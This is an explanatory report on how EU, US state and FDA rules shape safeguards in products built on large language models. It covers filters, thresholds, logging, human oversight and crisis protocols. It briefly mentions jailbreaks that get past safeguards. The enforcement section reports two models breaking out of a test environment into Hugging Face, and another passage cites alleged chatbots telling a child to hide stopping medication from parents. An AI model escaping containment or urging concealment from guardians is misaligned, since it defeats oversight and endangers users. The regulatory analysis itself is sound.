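# Compliance requirements for products built on large language models, and how they shape safeguards

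## What a language-model product is, where safeguards sit and which rules reach it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Most people use one through an LLM product, which combines the model with instructions, data sources, filters, an interface and human staff. Such products now give advice about symptoms, draft credit memos, tutor pupils and act as companions. Laws on AI, health, finance, privacy and consumer protection apply to them, as do governments' terms for buying software. These rules influence which safeguards, meaning measures intended to prevent or limit harm, a company builds into its product. They also affect what the company must test, what records it keeps and how fast it can make changes.

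### How a product is put together

Suppose a health insurer offers a chatbot that gives advice about symptoms to its members, who are adults and teenagers in California and Germany. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that offers the product. It rents access to the model from the developer, the company that trained it. When a member types that her chest has felt tight since morning, the insurer's software adds standing instructions, fetches passages from medical guidelines and sends everything to the model. A filter, meaning a separate classifier or rule that can block, change or escalate a message, may check her message before it reaches the model and the draft reply before it reaches her.

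Several organisations may therefore contribute to one answer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, distinguishes the supplier of the model, the integrator who builds the prompts and data connections, the deployer who sets policy, and the reviewers and regulators who oversee the result. None of them has a complete view of how the system behaves. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that this arrangement is common in medicine, where many products are built on general-purpose models from outside companies, which vary in how much they disclose about those models.

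Rules for software developed around simpler products. A symptom checker with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a tester can try every one. A 50-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>200</sup> possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. The same question can also produce different replies, because the model chooses each next word by probability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged in August 2026 that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its traditional testing. It is considering evaluating the finished product as users will encounter it, instead of the model alone, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

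Changes after release make matters worse. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists new models and new prompts among the ways these devices change. The developer may update the model while the insurer rewrites its instructions, so the product an inspector examined may differ from the one running a week later.

### Where a safeguard can sit

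Developers control **model training**. They reward replies that human raters prefer, so the model tends to decline dangerous requests and answer distress with care. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, retrained its default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The share of suicide-related replies that met the company's own rules then rose from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The other 9 percent still fell short, since training changes a model's tendencies but does not guarantee its behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages scarce in their training data, and that attackers keep finding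 "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past safeguards.

**Written instructions** are the easiest tool for the deployer to use. The insurer can tell the model not to name a diagnosis and to send anyone with chest pain to emergency services, and can change those instructions in minutes. The model usually follows them, but it receives instructions and user messages as the same kind of text, so a persistent user can sometimes get it to ignore the instructions.

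**Filters** work independently of the model's own judgement. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input filter that scores each prompt and leaves the action to the application, so a consumer chatbot and a regulated product can set different thresholds on the same scores. The output filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares a draft reply with lists of permitted and prohibited behaviour, and can stop a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the model. Filters vary a good deal in how much protection they give, so the mere presence of one is a weak assurance. In the tests that *SAFESHIELD* (2026) reports, a small open model blocked 69.0 percent of harmful prompts on its own and 88.0 percent with checks on both input and output, while a competing filter package blocked only 52.0 percent.

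No program can filter outputs perfectly for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on listed drug names meets that condition. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. In practice, ordinary error is the more immediate problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that a classifier underestimated the severity of some content and so failed to block it.

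**Restricted sources** tie replies to approved documents, such as clinical guidelines. This reduces invented facts and lets the product check each reply against the documents. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the guidelines support only three of a reply's four claims, so the reply scores 0.75, and a product with a threshold of 0.85 would send it to a reviewer. The method doesn't help where the guidelines don't cover the question or are out of date.

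**Fixed rules** take over from the model, or add to its reply, when a set condition is met. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small classifier that detects talk of suicide or self-harm in conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and triggers a banner with helplines. The banner's content does not depend on what the model writes, but whether it appears depends on the classifier, and the rest of the conversation still depends on the model. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests products for young people, found that Claude provided crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, but often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer teenagers elsewhere.

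**Human review** can catch errors that no rule anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it essential in some safety-critical uses and impractical in chat services with millions of users. Reviewers also tend to trust the machine too much. Some companies therefore reserve human review for selected cases. Anthropic, for example, has internal procedures for safety concerns raised through user reports or third-party referrals.

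**Account measures** apply safeguards to a person instead of a message. They include age checks, suspensions, and the teen protections and trusted contacts that OpenAI set out in September 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). They can reveal a pattern across many conversations that a filter checking one message would miss, but they fail when a teenager borrows a parent's login.

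**Monitoring after release** comes too late for the first person harmed, but it can find what the other measures let through. For example, OpenAI adjusted its thresholds after seeing the classifier's errors.

Each safeguard leaves a different trail. The table below extends the list of records that Chaturvedi and colleagues assign to each actor.

| Safeguard | What an inspector can examine | What remains unknown |
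|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer's model documentation and test reports | Whether the results hold inside this product |
| Written instructions | Dated versions of the text | Whether the model followed them |
| Filters | Test results, thresholds, scores and actions | Harmful cases that scored low |
| Restricted sources | The source list and the passages fetched for each reply | Whether the reply stated them correctly |
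| Fixed rules | The rule and a log of each time it fired | Whether indirect wording escaped the trigger |
| Human review | Sign-offs, overrides and response times | Whether the reviewer examined the reply or just approved it |
| Account measures | Age-check results, settings and suspensions | Who was typing |
| Monitoring | Trends, incident reports and corrections | Harm that nobody reported |

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of these measures and rated only 28 as high quality. They found that the most mature methods are those applied close to the model. The legal duties, however, are most detailed for human oversight and monitoring after release, which researchers have tested mainly in simulations. Companies must therefore build some of the required safeguards with little evidence on which design works.

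### Misses, false alarms and over-refusals

A safeguard can fail to catch a harmful case, which is a miss, or treat a harmless case as harmful, which is a false alarm. The trade-off between misses and false alarms depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

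If the insurer's chatbot has 100,000 users a week, 150 of them would be at risk at that rate. This example assumes the filter performs as in *SAFESHIELD*, catching 88 percent of harmful cases and passing 89.5 percent of harmless ones. Those rates come from general harmful prompts and are used here only for the arithmetic.

| | At risk (150) | Not at risk (99,850) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter raises an alarm | 132 caught | about 10,484 false alarms |
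| Filter stays silent | 18 misses | about 89,366 correctly passed |

Only about one alarm in 80 concerns a member at risk. If a nurse spent three minutes on each alarm, the insurer would need about 13 full-time nurses for this task. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a filter that never raised an alarm would be right 99.85 percent of the time and miss all 150 real cases. The insurer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues consider the choice of threshold as much a matter of accountability as of engineering, and want the deployer to record its reasons.

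Over-refusal means declining a request that the product should have answered. A false alarm from a filter doesn't have to cause over-refusal. If the chatbot blocks its reply at every alarm, more than 10,000 members a week get no answer to a reasonable question. It could instead answer and add a helpline number, so that these members still get an answer even though the number of false alarms is the same. A model can also over-refuse without a filter, for example by declining to tell a parent the safe dose of a common painkiller.

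### What force a rule has

Companies often speak of "compliance" with documents that differ greatly in legal weight. Statutes and the regulations made under them bind everyone within their scope, and an authority or court can penalize violations. The EU AI Act is one example, although its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

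Supervisory guidance explains how an authority reads the law and what its examiners expect. It usually creates no new duty, but a company that departs from it should be ready to explain why to those examiners. Some official papers carry even less weight. The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. A company that redesigns its product around the paper risks the agency later taking a different position.

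Technical standards are voluntary unless something else gives them force. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system: policies, roles, impact assessments, and controls on data and suppliers. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified insurer could still run a chatbot that gives bad advice. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A 2024 supplement covers twelve risks of generative AI, including confident false statements. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the framework gained practical force when federal purchasing guidance, sector regulators and state AI laws took it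 up.

Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. By October 2026 only one such standard for the AI Act had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Certificates under other standards may impress customers and examiners, but they do not create this presumption.

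Contract terms bind only the parties who sign them, but they can be stricter than any statute and take effect sooner. The developer can cut off an insurer that breaks the model's usage policy, and a government buyer can demand features that no law requires.

### Which rules apply

The purpose of a product usually matters most. Medical-device law depends on intended use, which is the purpose and users for which a company offers a product. For a November 2025 meeting on mental health products, the FDA counted products as devices if they were meant to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Anthropic states in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm that Claude is not intended to diagnose or treat. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that Aldo Badano, an FDA division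 director, named open-ended inputs and outputs as a reason intended use is difficult to define. The insurer has less room to dispute its product's intended use than a general chatbot company, because it offers advice about symptoms. In the EU, intended purpose and system design together determine the risk class, as *Who judges the judges?* (2026) explains, so the same rented model can face heavy duties in one product and light ones in another.

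It also matters who uses the product. Rules on minors apply if teenagers use it, and members of the public are less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer. If the chatbot also remembers users and chats with them as a friend would, a US state might class it as a companion chatbot, broadly one that gives human-like replies and sustains a relationship with the user.

Which rules apply also depends on whose data the product handles. Members describe their health, and US health-privacy law protects that information when an insurer holds it. EU data-protection law places it in a specially protected category. Both laws affect the safeguards, since a filter log that records who mentioned suicide is a sensitive health record.

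The buyer can add its own terms. The insurer's chatbot serves private customers, but if a US federal agency bought the chatbot for its staff, federal contract terms would also apply.

Finally, the rules depend on where a company offers the product. EU law applies to the chatbot if it serves members in Germany, and US federal and state rules apply if it serves members in California. A company serving both can run two versions, which requires two sets of tests and records, or apply the stricter rule everywhere, which may subject Californian members to restrictions that only European law requires.

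Regulators and public buyers have taken six main approaches to products like this one. The European Union requires companies to manage risk and document how they do it. US states specify required chatbot behaviour in statute, and China sets numerical tests for products before release. Medical-device regulators want evidence of competence for the intended use, while banking and securities supervisors hold institutions responsible for the tools they use. US government purchasers use contracts to limit a vendor's right to refuse. These approaches differ on whether a legal duty can become a pass-or-fail test, what data safeguards may record and use, who is responsible for a safeguard when the model is rented and keeps changing, and whether compliance makes users safer.

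## The European Union's approach: manage the risk and document it

The lawmakers who adopted the EU AI Act in 2024 could not list every way a language model might harm someone in 2028. Supporters of the Act conclude that the law should prescribe a process instead of a set of safeguards. A company must look for risks, reduce them, test the result and record what it did, and keep doing so for as long as the product is in use. It chooses the safeguards itself, because it knows the product better than any official does. Officials then check its reasoning and records.

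Supporters also point out that outsiders can see little of how an AI system works. In its overview of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment. Authorities can examine test results and logs even when nobody can explain the model's reasoning. Risk management also covers serious risks that the specific rules do not mention, so a company would have to deal with them even if its product met every rule on logging and accuracy.

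### Which products are high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by use into four tiers. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It imposes the most duties on high-risk systems, only disclosure duties on most chatbots, and almost none on the remaining systems, such as spam filters.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to check that product before sale. Many medical devices meet that condition.

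The health insurer with the symptom chatbot could therefore use one rented model in three products that carry different legal duties. An assistant that explains claim forms needs only a disclosure. A tool that assesses applicants and sets their health premiums is on the Annex III list. The symptom chatbot is high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside check. The insurer would normally be the "provider" of all three, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, even though another company trained the model.

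A listed system is exempt from the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that the exemption is narrow and that each system is assessed as a whole. Under that reading, a company could not avoid the tier by splitting a hiring tool into separate modules for reading and ranking CVs. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy notes that a company using the exemption must still document its assessment and enter the system in a public database. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy expected the final version by the end of 2026.

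### What each high-risk duty demands of a safeguard

The core of the approach is *Article 9*, which, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider estimates these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, takes account of what it learns after release, and adopts measures against them. For the symptom chatbot, foreseeable misuse would include a teenager using a parent's account, or a member who claims to be a nurse and asks what dose would be lethal.

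The measures follow an order of preference. The provider must reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, control what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice" therefore cannot replace a filter that the insurer could feasibly build. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

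Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Suppose the insurer requires its filter to catch at least 85 percent of messages describing an emergency. In a test on 200 such messages, the filter catches 176, or 88 percent, and passes. But with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 83 and 92 percent, so the insurer can't be confident that the filter meets the threshold. The same rate on 2,000 messages would narrow the range to roughly 86.5 to 89.5 percent.

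Article 9 does not set the sample size or the 85 percent threshold. It requires thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose and a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges the risk or by what measure. Setting the threshold in advance still has some value, because the insurer cannot look at a result of 80 percent and then decide that it was enough.

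Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release, and let deployers follow how the system operates. The Act does not specify which data fields a language-model product should log. A sensible log for the chatbot would include the versions of the model and the instructions, the guideline passages fetched, the filter's score, and any action by a nurse. The filter would need to write a record even when it let a message through, because a log of alarms alone would omit the messages it should have caught. Such a log would also hold a lot of health data, which privacy law restricts.

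Human oversight has its own article, Article 14. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
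- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must then assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements suit a tool that recommends a decision to an official, who can consider it before acting. They are harder to apply to a chatbot that answers members overnight, because a nurse cannot reverse advice that a member has already followed. The insurer could hold risky replies until a nurse approves them, let a nurse take over a live conversation, or review a sample each day and keep the power to switch off a topic. Each design could plausibly satisfy Article 14, but the first could delay urgent advice for hours and the third would leave almost every reply unreviewed. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies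 call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. The Act is precise only about remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare its accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, so a deployer can compare them with its own results. Robustness may require backup or fail-safe plans, such as having a chatbot send a fixed message instead of unfiltered replies if its output filter crashes. The cybersecurity duty covers poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make the model fail. For a language-model product, this suggests testing for jailbreaks and repeating the tests as attackers find new methods. A company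 that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, can count that compliance towards the cybersecurity duty.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release under a written plan, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

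Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. If the insurer found that its pricing tool had unlawfully charged one ethnic group more, it would have to inform the authority within 15 days of learning of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Medical devices mostly follow their own reporting rules. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authority it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. An engineer's first instinct after a harmful reply is to rewrite the instructions, so the company needs a way to preserve the failing version while taking it out of service.

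### What binds an ordinary chatbot

Annex III does not list general assistants, customer-service bots or companion chatbots as such, so a companion chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to for hours a day may avoid the duties that apply to a tool for ranking CVs. This may be the weakest point in a scheme that assigns duties by listed use, because the harm from a companion comes from the relationship rather than from any decision the system makes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice in November 2026.

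The bans still apply to such chatbots. A company may not offer one that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits a user's age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. Article 50 adds disclosure duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design their systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling by August 2026.

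For the insurer, the main safeguard under Article 50 is a clear notice, given by the start of the first conversation, that the member is talking to an AI. An inspector can check this quickly. The notice may keep a member from mistaking the chatbot for a nurse, but it doesn't improve the chatbot's advice.

The newest ban, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act, comes much closer to specifying safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct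 misuse.

The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts, list suitable measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controls on prompts and outputs, classifiers, usage restrictions, and channels for reporting abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider therefore needs test results for this particular harm, and must respond when users get around its defences. Testers who try to provoke prohibited output risk creating illegal material themselves, so the recitals allow for such tests where national law permits them. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material, not if the system produces it by accident.

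### Duties of the model's developer

Companies that develop general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and were trained using more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

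The Act places further duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples of systemic risk chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Bad advice about one member's chest pain is a different kind of harm, so although the developer's compliance gives the insurer useful documents, it is weak evidence that the symptom chatbot is safe.

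A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission told companies that declined to sign to expect more scrutiny. A developer can rely on the code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, but signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

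### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect three days later.

| Date | What starts to apply |
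|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by chatbots; the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for systems released before August 2026 |
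| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the insurer released its pricing tool in November 2027, it could keep using the same design. The exemption gives companies a reason to postpone a redesign, including one that would improve a safeguard. It may not last long for language-model products, though, because their models and instructions change often.

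The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Harmonised standards would turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into methods that an engineer can follow, but the only one listed in the Official Journal by October 2026 concerns how a company organises its work. VDE, a German technology association, describes another standard, EN 18228, as the basis for risk management under the Act, but it creates no presumption of compliance because it is not listed. For now, the insurer must show by its own evidence and reasoning that its thresholds, logs and oversight comply.

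The gap can also increase costs. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. If no such standards or specifications exist by August 2028, these manufacturers will have to pay an outside body to assess their products.

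### Enforcement so far

No authority can yet enforce the high-risk duties, the central part of the approach. The first action has concerned model developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The office also supervises most chatbots made by the company that developed the model, such as ChatGPT. It can inspect these companies' premises and order them to retain data. National authorities supervise most other products, including the insurer's.

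The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, inferred that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready, and either to have signed the Code of Practice or to meet its three chapters in another way. By November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

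These questions came after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Documentation helps regulators only if it reaches officials who have time to read it. The EU's model evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National preparations were further behind. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

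### Too demanding, or too easy to satisfy?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems. On this view, the Omnibus changed little of substance and only gave Brussels more time. The legal text partly supports her, since the amendments do not change the wording of Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15. When its deadline arrives, the insurer will have the same duties to test, log and provide oversight that it would have had in 2026.

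Parliament defended the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. According to the recitals, the burden was heavier than expected partly because standards and national authorities were late. If so, more time helps, because companies spend less on compliance when they know what will pass. EU banks seem to have seen some benefit, since Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that they were glad of the extra time.

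Some of the changes were substantive. The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized companies simplify their technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger ones. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's duties for regulated products, if product law already gives equal protection. That could save a medical-device maker a good deal of duplicate work but wouldn't help a company that sells hiring software, so Raposo's criticism is stronger for the uses in Annex III than for regulated products.

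Other critics worry that companies can satisfy the process too easily because they set their own thresholds. The insurer's filter has a catch rate of 88 percent, so it passes if the insurer sets the threshold at 85 percent and fails if the insurer sets it at 90. For most Annex III systems, no outsider checks that choice before release, because only biometric systems may need an independent assessment. Civil society groups and researchers raised a related objection about advanced models in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

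Defenders can reply that no single number would suit every product. A filter that misses one emergency in ten might be tolerable in a chatbot about claim forms, where emergencies are rare and members do not expect medical help, but not in a chatbot that asks people to describe their symptoms. The company must also justify its threshold in documents that an authority can demand, and incident reports may later show that it chose badly. Harmonised standards should eventually narrow the choice.

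The first of these replies is persuasive and explains why the Act has no universal pass mark. The others depend on inspectors and standards that are mostly not yet in place. There is also little agreement on what inspectors should measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical researchers measure invented facts and bias, while governance researchers don't measure the quality of oversight or whether injured people obtain a remedy. Until that changes, an inspector can establish that the insurer set a threshold, tested against it and kept the results, but has no agreed basis for deciding whether 85 percent was high enough.

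## US state chatbot laws: write the required behaviour into statute

State legislators in the United States directly specify the behaviour they require of a companion chatbot, such as telling users that it is not human or referring a suicidal user to a helpline. This leaves the company less room to decide what is good enough. If a statute requires a reminder every three hours and the reminder never appears, the company has violated the statute, and nobody has to judge whether an 85 percent threshold was high enough.

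The case for this approach rests on harms that families and prosecutors have already described. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to the main AI companies about reports from parents. Some parents reported that chatbots with adult personas had pursued romances with children. Another report described a chatbot that told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Many of these claims remain allegations, but they specify who was at risk and what the chatbot did. Legislators could therefore prohibit that conduct without waiting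 for each company to identify the danger in its own risk assessment.

Duties named in a statute are also easier to check. A parent can see whether the chatbot claimed to be a real person, a prosecutor can ask for the crisis protocol, and a court can compare a transcript with the statute's list. Prosecutors can also sue under general consumer protection law, as eight states did against OpenAI in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But under a statute that names the conduct, they don't have to persuade a court that, say, flattering a child is an unfair business practice. The drawback is that such a statute covers only the harms legislators knew about when they wrote it.

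### What the twelve states require

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have since enacted second, stricter laws. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). A Michigan bill had cleared only one chamber by 19 November (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

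Other counts are higher because they use a broader definition. An August edition of the same tracker, Gluck and Fryc's (2026) *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, also lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, for a total of 15 states. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* adds two Tennessee laws, one of which prohibits training a chatbot to be manipulative.

The table compares the twelve states, using the analysis by Tobey and colleagues and adding New York's second law.

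| Subject | Which states | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve | Some require a notice at the start, others repeat it during long conversations. Washington also requires companies to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. |
| Extra protection for minors | All except Rhode Island | In most states, the duties apply if the company knew or should have known that the user was under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. |
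| Crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation for repeated or severe signs. Several states add other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence. |
| Claims to be a licensed professional | Several | Most of these rules concern mental health. Colorado's also covers other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. |

A company can meet the first duty with a fixed rule that displays a notice. The crisis protocol needs a classifier to recognise the danger and a fixed rule to respond, and most of these states prohibit companies from offering a chatbot without such a protocol. The duties towards minors are harder to meet because they depend on the user's age. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that some safety advocates see a loophole in bills that apply these duties only when a company is nearly certain that a user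 is a minor. Under such a bill, a company could suspect that a free user without an account is 13 and still treat her as an adult.

Most of the state laws apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or narrow functions, so most would probably not cover the health insurer's symptom chatbot unless it began to remember members and chat with them as a friend.

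General assistants are the most disputed case. NPR found that technology companies helped draft many of the state bills, and that some laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. California's definition seems broader. The Assembly committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

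### How the wording changes the safeguard

Most of the laws require "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from harming minors, for example by producing sexual content or discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. A company can respond with training, written instructions and a filter on replies. One bad reply does not prove a violation, since the legal question is whether the measures were reasonable. The company therefore needs records of what it tested, what it found and why it rejected stronger options. This wording allows safeguards to improve with the technology, but like the EU's rules, it does not specify how many bad replies are too many.

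Oregon's law requires more when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides. If a user writes that he wants to die, sees a helpline number, and writes the same thing ten minutes later, a simple trigger would show him the number again. To comply, the product must detect that the first referral did not end the danger and move to another step that clinicians have helped design, such as asking whether he is safe now or offering to connect him to a counsellor.

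Hawaii's is the only other law of the twelve that refers to clinical practice, and it does so indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Both laws draw on knowledge that engineers lack. However, clinicians developed most of their practices for conversations between people, so experts may disagree about the best practice for a chatbot.

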